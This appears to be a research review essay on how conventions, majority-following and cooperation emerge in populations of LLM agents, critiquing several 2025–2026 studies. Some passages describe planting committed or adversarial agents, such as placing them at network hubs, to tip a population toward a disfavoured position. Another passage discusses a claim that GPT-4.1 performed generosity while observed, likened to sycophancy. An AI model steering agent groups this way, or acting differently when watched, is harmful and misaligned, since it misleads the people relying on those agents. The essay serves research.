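In all these groups, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded probabilities for networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, in which each agent meets only its neighbours. Giving every agent four fixed partners made agreement up to twelve times slower. It also allowed Llama groups to agree on "old" or "young", which they had failed to do when everyone could meet.

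The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents, "she" won every run against "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four partners.

Passaro and colleagues also measured tipping points with 10,000 agents, placing the committed agents at random. These are the medians across word pairs, in percent of the population:

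| Model | Favoured word, all can meet | Favoured word, four partners | Other word, all can meet | Other word, four partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7 | 30.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5 | 42.2 | 23.0 | 7.0 |
| Phi-4 | 28.8 | 12.8 | 26.2 | 10.2 |

Conventions in GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations are easier to overturn when agents have few connections than when everyone can meet, but Llama's favoured words became harder to overturn. The models in these and the earlier tests date from 2023 to early 2025, and their results differ so much that it would be unwise to assume any particular tipping point for a newer model.

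On a network with hubs, which are agents with many more partners than most, the tipping point depends on where the committed agents are. The median was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest partners. Passaro and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need the fewest agents by targeting hubs. A designer planting committed agents for a good purpose would presumably choose hubs too.

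Tipping may depend more on how often committed agents speak than on how many there are. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 partners each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they filled about 16% of the places in all conversations. The least-connected 35% had about four partners each and also filled about 16%. This is only a rough guide, because the mean tipping points fit it less well than the medians.

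An agent's influence can also depend on its model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that in groups that mix models, the stronger model's choice prevails, apparently because larger models stick more firmly to whichever name is most common in their memory.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections to the original experiment. The first is that agreement was trivial. They point out that after a match, the simulation code removes every name except the matched one from an agent's list, so the agent would pick that name again because it had no alternatives.

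*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game. It might have been better to question whether the rule affected what the agents read, because one of the histories in the researchers' analysis of Llama 3.1 is a mismatch followed by a match, and the mismatch stays in the agent's memory. In the later simulations by Flint and colleagues, an agent's memory loses only its oldest interaction, and groups still agree.

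Such a rule wouldn't guarantee agreement anyway. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a version in which a model decides only whether to accept a word its partner proposes. If it accepts, both agents discard all their other words. With very little randomness in the model's output, groups of 150 Phi-3 agents still had about seven words in use after 90,000 interactions. The agents often turned down words already on their lists, which was sensible because the prompt asked whether to add the word.

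The objection about data leakage is harder to answer. Data leakage means that a model read about the test or its results during training. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said to repeat a name that had worked, but fewer predicted that everyone would settle on one choice. The agents might therefore be reproducing what they had read about such games, which would look the same as working out a convention for themselves.

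Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models' answers were about a different game, one with only two players. When they asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, every answer was one player. GPT-4.1 had predicted that two players would keep using the first name that worked. If agents in a group did that, different pairs would keep different names and the group would stay divided.

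Neither side can settle much by questioning the models, because a model's answers about a game may not reveal what drives its choices while playing. In BenchForm, for example, GPT-4o rarely acknowledged the influence of peers it had just followed. The reply's logic still holds, because repeating a name after a match, the one move the models clearly knew, isn't enough to unite a group. Copying the partner after every mismatch isn't enough either, since the two agents swap names.

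The data leakage objection does apply to the claim that agreement was spontaneous. The models may have played sensibly because they had read about coordination games or because the prompt spelled out the points, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Anagnou and Salge add that the experimenters supplied the agents' goal, so the results are little evidence of which conventions agents would form without one. Tanaka's results weaken this point somewhat, because GPT-4o groups reached agreement with no reward in the prompt.

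Neither objection explains collective bias. A rule that removes unmatched names treats Q and M alike, and Llama 3.1 could not have learned from a published result that M beats Q. Like everything a model does, the preference must come from training in some looser sense, but that is different from recalling a known finding.

The tipping points are mixed evidence on whether the agents were following a memorised script. An agent that knows only that it should match its partner will switch once enough of its partners insist on the other name, so the switching doesn't rule out a script, as the reply argues it does. But recall can't easily explain the size of the tipping points. Models that were reproducing the published experiments should have switched when around 25% of agents were committed to the other name, yet one committed agent in 48 was enough for Llama 3 to abandon Q, and Llama 3.1 abandoned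 it with none. This spread also counts against the reply's statement that the tipping points match those of people and theoretical models.

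## How a majority can hold a population to a position its members disfavour

In the naming game, each agent learned about its group one partner at a time. In other systems, an agent can read everyone's position at once, for example in a shared discussion or a list of votes. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied such groups and found a simple law for how agents follow the majority they see. A follow-up study used this law to predict when a majority can hold a group to a position its members would otherwise tend to reject.

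### Agents that see every choice

In an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, half of the agents start out supporting the letter k and half the letter z. A program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of every other agent's letter and has it choose which letter to support. The prompt describes the others as its friends but doesn't tell it to agree with them. The agent has no memory, and the list leaves out its own current letter, so its choice depends only on which letters the others support at that moment. A round has as many choices as there are agents. The researchers swap the two letters at random to cancel any preference a model has for one of them.

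In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous within ten rounds in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

The state of a group with two options, A and B, is its collective opinion

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

Here N is the size of the group, while N_A and N_B count its members on each side. The value of m runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to 1, when everyone holds A. In nine of the ten models, an agent's probability of choosing A closely followed

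P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The fitted number β is the majority force. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random, and at very high values it always joins the majority. With β = 2 and 60% of the group on A (m = 0.2), it chooses A 69% of the time. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

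Physicists use the same formula in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the way most of the others do. It shows when a small majority will grow. Each agent makes a new choice about once per round, which pulls m toward 2P(m) − 1, or tanh(βm):

change in m per round ≈ tanh(βm) − m

When m is small, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the change in m is about (β − 1) × m. A small majority therefore grows until m = tanh(βm) if β is above 1, and shrinks back to an even split if β is below 1.

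Unanimity needs a stronger majority force. In a unanimous group, each agent still picks the other letter with probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) defections per round. This number is below one only if β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by calculating how much m fluctuates.

In most models, β also fell as the group grew. Each of these models therefore has a critical group size, beyond which unanimity would take impractically long. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached a critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In one simulation, which began with 150 Llama 3 agents, any group that failed to agree within ten rounds split in two by letter. The splitting continued until the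 groups were small enough to agree.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents only read a list and don't maintain relationships.

### When agents have a preference

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the letters with positions that models might prefer or reject. They tested nine models on 100 pairs in groups of 50. Most pairs were political, such as gun control and gun rights, but six were of the kind "pizza" and "pasta". The formula now needs a second fitted number, h, for the agents' bias:

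P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

A positive h favours A and a negative h favours B. The bias works like an addition to the majority, so h = 0.1 has the same effect as moving another 5% of the group from B to A.

One pair of positions given to groups of Gemma 3 27B agents was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the agents started evenly split, the groups consistently moved to gender self-identification. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups moved to one side and some to the other. When 90% started there, virtually all the groups stayed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model always ended up supporting renewable energy, whatever the starting majority.

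The formula explains the difference. A group stops moving when

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If β is above 1 and the bias is weak, this equation has three solutions. There is a stable one on each side, and an unstable one between them that divides the starting points leading to A from those leading to B. As the bias toward A gets stronger, the stable solution on the B side and the unstable one move closer together, until they merge and disappear. At that point the curve tanh[β(m + h)] just touches the straight line m, so the two have the same slope:

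β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives |m| = √(1 − 1/β)

Substituting this into the equation for m gives the boundary, the strongest bias that still allows a lasting majority on the disfavoured side:

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the boundary is about 0.27.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split picks A about 60% of the time, and a group that starts evenly divided ends with nearly everyone on A. But the unstable solution is at m = −0.20, so if more than about 60% of the agents start on B, the group tends to move further toward B and settle near m = −0.93. About 48 of 50 agents then hold B, and any agent asked to choose again picks A less than 4% of the time. Random choices will eventually carry a finite group back to A, which is why physicists call such a state metastable. But by the same formulas, the wait would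 typically be thousands of rounds for 50 agents, and it grows exponentially with the size of the group.

The agents don't have to be nearly neutral for this to happen. These are the boundaries for several values of β, with the probability that an agent at the boundary picks its favoured position when it sees an even split:

| Majority force β | Strongest bias that allows a lasting opposed majority | Picks favoured position from an even split |
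|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

When β is 4, a majority can hold agents to B even though they would choose A 98% of the time if the group were evenly split.

### How often a majority could last

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell inside the boundary, where an opposed majority can last. The figure was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off and 30% for GPT-5 mini with reasoning set to its minimum. Calling these two models "Gemini" and "ChatGPT" makes the result sound broader than it is, because both are small, cheap versions of their families.

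De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary on 20 random pairs for each model, starting each group with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. These majorities generally persisted for pairs inside the boundary and broke down for pairs outside it, which is good evidence that the formula works in this setting. The exact percentages are less reliable because they vary with the prompt's wording. Across five different introductions to the prompt, the S-shaped curve remained, but β and h changed enough that a pair could be inside the boundary with one introduction and outside it with another.

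The percentages also don't measure how often such majorities arise. From an even start, groups move toward the position they favour, and in these experiments the researchers set up the opposed majorities themselves. Chance could produce one in a small group. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, if 50 agents got their starting positions by coin toss, at least 31 would start on B about 6% of the time. With 1,000 agents, chance would practically never put the same share on B.

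A group could also inherit its majority. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase. This seems more likely than a majority forming by chance, since agents often start work on something others have already shaped.

### What "misaligned" means here

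De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite side from the one it would reach after an even start. For example, a group whose agents slightly prefer pizza is misaligned if it stays with pasta. Flint and colleagues use the term similarly for the naming game, and they state that this kind of misalignment does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values.

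De Marzo and colleagues go further and argue that a group pushed to the other side "would systematically deviate from human values". Their experiments don't support this. Most of the pairs are political questions on which people disagree, so neither side represents human values in general. The agents also only named a position, so the experiments didn't test the more important question of whether a majority could lead agents to carry out a harmful request that each would refuse alone.

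The claim that the agents were aligned individually is also questionable, because the researchers estimated h from agents that were reading a list of 49 others. Even an evenly divided list could affect an agent's preference, so its preference before meeting any peers could be stronger, weaker or for the opposite position. In the naming game, some preferences appeared only after agents had a history.

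Agents in this set-up also had little to base their choice on except the majority. They saw no arguments, had no record of their own earlier position, and had to reply only with the position they wanted to support. An agent might be less likely to switch if it could remember choosing A or had to give a reason for the change. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, which used questions with right answers, written reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers.

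In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo described the design of the letters experiment as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer" and said that goals or rewards should make coordination easier. That is plausible when both options serve the goal equally well, but if one serves it better, the goal also gives an agent a reason to resist a majority that has chosen the other.

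### After committed agents leave

A group can keep a position its members disfavour after the agents that moved it there have left. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents, which always supported biological sex classification, to 50 ordinary Gemma 3 27B agents that supported gender self-identification. The ordinary agents switched to biological sex classification and kept that position after the committed agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to renewable energy after the committed agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

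Once the ordinary agents have switched, each one sees a majority made up of the others, so they keep one another at the new position even if none of them has a memory. This effect is called hysteresis. It also occurs in a magnet that stays magnetised after the external field is switched off.

The number of committed agents needed depends on β and h. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases. Their main demonstration needed 35 committed agents, or 41% of the enlarged group, so the phrase "small numbers of adversarial agents" in their summary applies only to the most vulnerable pairs. Tipping points in the naming game varied just as widely.

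Moving a group away from its preference is also harder than moving it back. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the formulas put the tipping point for moving a group from A to B at about 14 committed agents for every 50 ordinary ones (22% of the total). Returning it to A takes about 6 (10%), because the ordinary agents are biased toward A. Removing the 14 committed agents would leave the group on B.

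To measure hysteresis more systematically, the researchers changed the number of committed agents in small steps, first in one direction and then in the other. Groups switched sides at different points on the two passes, and on average these points were close to the predicted ones. The method may exaggerate the gap between the two switching points, because the researchers allowed only 50 individual choices after each step before measuring, about one per ordinary agent, and some groups were probably still moving. This problem doesn't affect the result with the 35 committed agents, where the position lasted after they had left.

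In all these tests, every agent could see all the others. The tipping points could differ when agents have only a few contacts, as they did in the naming-game networks of Passaro and colleagues.

### Does the majority force weaken in larger groups?

The two studies found different effects of group size on β. In the letters experiment, β fell in most models as groups grew. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia), the journal version, repeats that finding. In the experiment with positions, β stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias tended to weaken. That check covered three models and three pairs.

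The two results imply opposite risks. If β keeps falling as groups grow, it eventually drops below 1, and a large enough group can't sustain a majority for any position. If β holds steady while the bias weakens, larger groups are easier to hold to a position their members disfavour.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the letters experiment with six models, including some newer ones. These are the critical group sizes from both studies:

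| Model | De Marzo and colleagues | Itkin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Llama 3.3 for Itkin) | 30 | 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | – |
| DeepSeek-chat | – | none |
| GLM-5.2 | – | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | none |

The columns use different standards. Itkin's limit is the group size at which β falls to 1 and a group can no longer keep a majority, while De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity. DeepSeek-chat, for example, had a β of about 1.9 at every group size, which is enough to keep about 97% of a group on one side indefinitely, but its groups would have trouble becoming unanimous above about 45 agents.

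Itkin argues that β falls as the group grows because models have trouble reading long lists. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the totals for each letter, its β no longer fell. De Marzo and colleagues had already rejected this explanation. They asked models which letter appeared most often in a sequence, and accuracy changed little with length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose groups of 50 never agreed, was right 80% of the time on nearly evenly split sequences of 501 letters, compared with 76% for GPT-4o.

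Itkin's own check gave a similar result, since GPT-4o did not get worse with length when asked only which opinion was more common. Both sets of results are consistent if GPT-4o can find the majority when asked to but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its own choice. Giving it the totals would then mean it no longer had to work out the majority itself.

GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently followed even weak majorities at every size tested. This suggests that the decline is mostly a weakness of older models, which would explain part of the disagreement, though perhaps not all of it, because the two studies by De Marzo and colleagues also used different options and prompts.

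De Marzo and colleagues expect opposed majorities to become a bigger problem as models improve. The larger model usually had the higher β in each of the three families they compared, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. Soffer and colleagues found that larger models were less likely to adopt a wrong answer, which may seem to conflict with this result, but the tasks differ. A more capable agent is better able to resist the majority when it can work out the right answer for itself, but when the options are two meaningless letters, its ability mostly helps it read which one is ahead.

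### Groups that exchange degrees of belief

In a study with a different design, the majority had no such hold in several of the models. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026), each agent gave the probability that a claim was true, read one peer's figure and revised its own. Dhayalkar measured how eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, revised their figures for many combinations of their own belief and the peer's, then used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents.

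A population's average starting belief often made little difference. With the two smallest models, populations that started at 30% ended at the same level as those that started at 70%. With four others, each 10-point difference at the start left a difference of about 2 to 5 points at the end. A small drift in each exchange added up over 30 rounds and decided the outcome. With four of the eight models, the drift led most populations to believe common misconceptions. For Qwen2.5 7B, this happened in 83% of the runs on false claims.

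Dhayalkar also made up to 10% of the population committed agents, which always gave the true position. They moved the final average by at most 15 percentage points. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents disrupt agreement instead of persuading the others. With Qwen2.5 3B, for example, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 91% to 17%.

That drop may come partly from how agreement was measured. A run counted as agreement if the standard deviation of beliefs was below 0.12. If 10% of a population is fixed at 95% and everyone else is at 50%, the standard deviation is 0.135, so including the committed agents in the calculation could have put a run over the threshold even when all the other agents agreed.

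The small shift in the average doesn't contradict the tipping points either, because many of those are well above 10%. The weak effect of the starting point is harder to reconcile with them. In the experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, an agent had to pick a side after seeing the whole group, so a large majority influenced every choice. Dhayalkar's agents saw one peer at a time and could move partway towards its position, so each model's own drift could more easily determine the result.

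## Using always-generous agents to raise cooperation

A few committed agents can move a whole group to a new position, so a designer might add some that always cooperate. Hu and colleagues tried this with "anchoring agents", which are programmed to put everything they own into a common pool in every round. The other agents gave more when grouped with them, but Hu and colleagues conclude that this cooperation was only compliance because it did not continue in a new group. The rise in giving looks real for the models they tested, but the evidence that it was only compliance is much weaker.

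### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. According to *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, people usually contribute 40 to 60% of what they have at first and less as the rounds go by. The paper's preferred explanation is that groups contain a mix of selfish players, altruistic players, and conditional cooperators, who give as long as others do.

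The version Hu and colleagues used has ten agents and ten rounds, and each agent starts with 10 tokens. If agent i has wealth W_i and gives a share c_i of it, its wealth after the round is

W_i × (1 − c_i) + (3/10) × Σ_j W_j c_j

The first term is what the agent kept, and the second is its tenth of the tripled pool. Each token put into the pool returns 0.3 tokens to the agent that gave it and 0.3 to each of the other nine, so the giver loses 0.7 tokens and the group gains 2. If all ten agents give everything, each goes from 10 tokens to 30 in one round. If nine give everything and one gives nothing, the nine end with 27 each and the free-rider with 37.

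An agent can give a lot in this game for purely selfish reasons. Giving nothing is the best selfish choice in any single round, but it may not be over several rounds, because agents begin each round with whatever they had at the end of the last one. Suppose nine agents always give everything and two rounds remain. A tenth agent that keeps everything both times finishes with 109.9 tokens. If it gives everything in the first of those rounds and nothing in the second, it finishes with 111, because its gift made the others richer and they put that wealth back into the pool. Even against nine agents that always give only 55% of their wealth, a purely selfish agent would do best to give everything in the first eight of ten rounds.

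### What fixed givers did to the others

The idea of planting a member who always gives comes from experiments with people. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, had students in groups of four choose 20 times whether to give all or none of a small sum. Each unit given returned 0.67 to every member. In some groups, one member was a confederate who gave every time. Over the last five rounds, the other students in those groups gave 65% of the time, compared with 36% for students in groups without a confederate.

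Their paper also contains a less encouraging result. In an older data set that they reanalysed, some students had chosen to give something in every round. When each unit contributed returned 0.75 to each group member, the others in their groups made larger contributions than students in other groups did. When it returned 0.3, they contributed more often but not in larger amounts. Hu and colleagues also used a return of 0.3, but the difference in group size is important. That return triples the pool with ten agents but multiplies it by only 1.2 with four people.

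Hu and colleagues ran their game with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each group of ten included zero, one or two fixed givers. In public groups, the agents saw what every member had contributed, while in anonymous groups they saw only the average. Some groups were told the game would last ten rounds, and others that it would continue indefinitely. Three runs of each of the 36 combinations gave 108 sessions. In every round, an agent wrote out its reasoning, predicted the average share the others would give and chose its own.

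These are the trends in the share of wealth that agents gave, leaving out the fixed givers themselves:

| Condition | Effect on the trend | Resulting change per round |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, no fixed givers | – | −0.031 |
| One fixed giver | +0.029 | −0.002 |
| Two fixed givers | +0.043 | +0.012 |
| Contributions public, no fixed givers | +0.031 | 0.000 |

Giving typically started at around 55% in groups without fixed givers. If it changed at a constant rate from there, it would end at about 27% with no fixed givers, 53% with one and 66% with two. Making contributions public, which requires no extra resources, helped about as much as adding one fixed giver.

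The −0.031 is the trend for DeepSeek-V3, which Hu and colleagues used as their reference model. GPT-4.1's giving started 12 percentage points higher and fell faster, by about 0.045 per round. For Gemini, the statistical model adds 0.044 to the trend, so its giving would have risen by 0.013 per round with no fixed givers. DeepSeek-V3's giving rose that fast only with two fixed givers. So the decline that fixed givers are meant to prevent does not occur in all language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* supports this. In its public goods game, with four agents and a return of 0.4, eight of eleven models began close to the human level of giving, but none finished close to it.

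Unconditional cooperators do not help every model. *SODE* (2026) compared groups in which 40% of members were what it calls resilient cooperators with groups that had none. The ordinary agents' cooperation rose by about 9 percentage points in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but fell by about 10 points in models trained only to follow instructions.

### How much is arithmetic

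Two agents that always give everything raise a group's average even if nobody imitates them. Suppose ten agents each give 50%, so any one agent sees the other nine average 50%. If two of those nine are replaced with agents that always give 100% and the other seven don't change, the nine average (7 × 50 + 2 × 100) / 9, or about 61%.

If everyone in the first group, which has no fixed givers, always gives 50%, each agent's wealth doubles every round and reaches 10,240 tokens after ten rounds. In the second group, if the ordinary agents also give 50%, each of them ends with about 23,800 tokens and each fixed giver with about 18,300. The ordinary agents end with more than twice as much as those in the first group, although they give the same share. The fixed givers finish behind the agents they helped, but well ahead of everyone in the first group.

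Hu and colleagues wanted to know what else changed, so they split each agent's choice into three parts. With A for the average share that the others really gave, E for the share the agent expected them to give, and c for the share it gave itself,

c = A + (E − A) + (c − E)

The middle term is the agent's error in belief, which is negative if it underestimated how much the others would give. The last term is the agent's deviation from its belief, which the paper treats as preference or strategy. This deviation is negative when the agent gives less than it expects from others, which the paper interprets as free-riding.

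Take one agent, with invented numbers, before and after two of its nine companions become fixed givers:

| | No fixed givers | Two fixed givers |
|---|---|---|
| Others' actual giving (A) | 50% | 61% |
| What the agent expects (E) | 50% | 58% |
| What the agent gives (c) | 50% | 55% |
| Error in belief (E − A) | 0 | −3 |
| Deviation from belief (c − E) | 0 | −3 |

This agent has become more generous and more optimistic about its companions. The decomposition still classifies it as a pessimist and a free-rider, because the always-generous agents raised the standard of comparison by more than the agent changed.

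Hu and colleagues report the same pattern. Agents in groups with two fixed givers underestimated the group by 0.050 more than agents in groups with none, and the effect on deviation from belief was −0.041. They conclude that fixed givers made agents more sceptical and encouraged free-riding, so the rise in cooperation hid "a deterioration in moral preference".

Most of that conclusion follows from the set-up. In a group without fixed givers, the average gap between what agents give and what their companions give is zero, whatever anyone does. With two fixed givers, if the eight ordinary agents give an average share x, each one's companions average (7x + 2)/9. The average gap is then

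x − (7x + 2)/9 = −2(1 − x)/9

This gap is negative unless the ordinary agents also give everything. The error in belief and the deviation from belief must add up to it, so at least one of them must be negative on average. If both reported effects refer to groups with two fixed givers, they sum to −0.091, which is the gap the formula gives when ordinary agents give 59%. Only the split between the two parts is an empirical finding, and it is almost even. On average, agents gave about four points less than they expected from the others. This could be mild free-riding, but it could equally be that agents match the ordinary members of their group and ignore the two that always give everything.

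A better design would keep the companions' average cooperation constant and vary only whether one of them always gives. *Ripples in the pond* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) did this with 108 students, each playing with three simulated partners who together cooperated about two thirds of the time in both conditions. Students with a constant giver in their group cooperated in 6.5 of the last ten rounds, compared with 5.6 for the others (p = 0.027). Consistency therefore seems to have some influence on people beyond its effect on the average. No comparable result exists for the three models Hu and colleagues used.

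The trends show that the ordinary agents changed, because the figures exclude the always-generous agents' contributions. But agents that only try to match what others give would produce the same trends.

### Moving the agents to strangers

After the tenth round, Hu and colleagues tested whether the agents had internalised a norm of giving. Each agent read that it was in a one-off game with nine strangers. The game had no always-generous agents, and the agent had no contribution history, only its last summary of its beliefs. It then decided how many of 10 tokens to give.

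Agents that had spent ten rounds with one or two always-generous agents did not give significantly more than agents that had met none. Giving varied much more between models. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4.1 tokens, Gemini far more and GPT-4.1 very little. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier cooperation was context-dependent compliance. They also write in their summary that most agents returned to self-interest, which fits GPT-4.1 but hardly describes Gemini or DeepSeek-V3. Even DeepSeek-V3 gave away about two fifths of its tokens in a game where giving could not benefit the giver.

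With only three runs per combination, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Ten agents that have played together share a history, so they don't count as ten independent observations. Hu and colleagues also used a setting that makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so the three runs probably resemble one another more than three groups of people would. If their regression follows the usual coding, its "main effect" compares only three groups with three others, all using the reference model under one combination of visibility and horizon. They report that the effect was not significant but don't say how large it might have been.

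The test also removed nearly everything that could have carried a norm into a new group. People remember their old group when they join a new one, but the agents had only a short summary about people they would never meet again. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the students moved to new partners after 15 rounds, and 85% of those who had met a constant giver gave in the first round of the new game, against 67% of the others. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a small pre-study that needs replication. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that agents with no record of earlier rounds hardly reciprocate, while a record of two rounds changes how they play. Deleting the record therefore changes behaviour by itself, whatever the agent experienced before.

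Conditional cooperation explains the result without any change in values. An agent that gives about what it expects from others will give more when two of them always give. With nine strangers, it has no reason to expect the same generosity, so its giving returns to where it started. A selfish agent would also have had reason to give early in the long game but not in the one-off game, so a fall in giving like GPT-4.1's could simply mean that the agent understood the rules.

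"Compliance" is also an odd name for what happened in the first ten rounds. In Kelman's account, compliance lasts only while the source of influence can observe the behaviour. The fixed givers had their effect in the anonymous groups too, where agents could not see each other's contributions. Public groups are a better place to look for compliance, and making contributions public did raise giving over time.

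The one exception to the lack of transfer was GPT-4.1, whose agents gave more to strangers if they had come from public groups with two fixed givers (an interaction effect of 2.1 tokens, p < 0.05). In those groups, GPT-4.1 had also given slightly more than it expected the others to give. Hu and colleagues call this a chameleon effect. They think the model was performing generosity while observed, much as a sycophantic model agrees with its user, and that it kept up the performance with strangers.

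This interpretation is hard to test because either outcome counts as evidence against internalisation. Hu and colleagues called it compliance when giving did not carry over and a mask when it did. They even cite GPT-4.1's "immediate reversion to self-interest when the scrutiny was removed" as confirmation, although the model kept giving more in the condition they are explaining. The simplest objection is that the exception may be chance, since it is one barely significant result among many interactions, from a handful of groups. If the effect is real, it is the best sign in the experiment that a habit of giving can carry over.

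A more useful test would remove the fixed givers and keep the rest of the group together. When De Marzo and colleagues did this with political positions, their agents kept the new position. The eight remaining agents might likewise stay generous because they have learned to expect giving from one another. Their generosity might also decay, since each agent can gain in the short term by giving less, an incentive that was absent when agents named political positions. Hu and colleagues removed the fixed givers, the other group members and the history at once, so their result doesn't show which would happen.

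### What the agents wrote

Hu and colleagues found further support for their view in the agents' written reasoning. They counted Chinese keywords on four themes, and these are the averages per 100 characters:

| Theme | No fixed givers | One | Two | F-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.75 | 4.65 |
| Self-interest | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 37.70 |
| Risk and fear | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 8.54 |
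| Trust | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 8.65 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that fixed givers work as a safety net, which lets agents stop worrying about risk without becoming more trusting or more moral. Their data don't support a conclusion this strong. Words about risk fell by 0.03 per 100 characters, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. Words about trust rose by 0.01, a slightly larger proportional change, and the F-value, a measure of how clearly the groups differ, is nearly the same for both. Yet they treat the change in risk words as a shift in thinking and the change in trust words as an artifact of the large sample. Words about self-interest have by far the highest F-value, but their frequency drops with one fixed giver and almost returns to its original level with two.

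Even a large change in the use of risk words would be ambiguous, because the list includes "free-riding" and "betrayal", and agents in a group with less free-riding have less of it to write about. The reasoning was also somewhat less positive in tone with two fixed givers, with the score falling from 0.988 to 0.961, which Hu and colleagues describe as calm compliance. They also found that the reasoning changed by about the same amount between the first and last rounds in every condition. This is weak evidence against any deep change in how the agents reasoned, since an agent that always reasons "I will match what the others give" would also show little change while its giving rose.

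A model's written answers may not match its actions. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models which of two strategies would earn more at different levels of risk. Three mostly answered correctly but then contributed almost the same amount at every level.

### Leaving the givers in place

Even if Hu and colleagues are right that cooperation lasts only while the fixed givers are present, a designer who controls the group can often keep them there. A fixed giver doesn't need a language model, since a few lines of code can contribute everything each round. Anagnou and Salge's proposed definition of norms allows for this kind of cooperation, since it covers both patterns that last only while a group maintains them and internalised ones that persist afterwards.

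Keeping the givers brings problems of its own, and one is that companions may learn to leave the work to them. Huynh and colleagues used a game in which six players with 40 units each put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses a target of 120, everyone may lose whatever they have left. An equal share is 20 units each. The researchers seated each model with five scripted partners that always gave 4, who reach the target by the sixth round without any help. These are the average units that each model gave over a whole game:

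| Model | With copies of itself | With five always-generous partners |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

None of the five models copied their generous partners in any useful sense, and four gave less when playing with them, although Grok's drop was small. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini mostly stopped once the pool reached the target, which was sensible because further giving achieved nothing. Qwen3 and Grok kept giving after that point.

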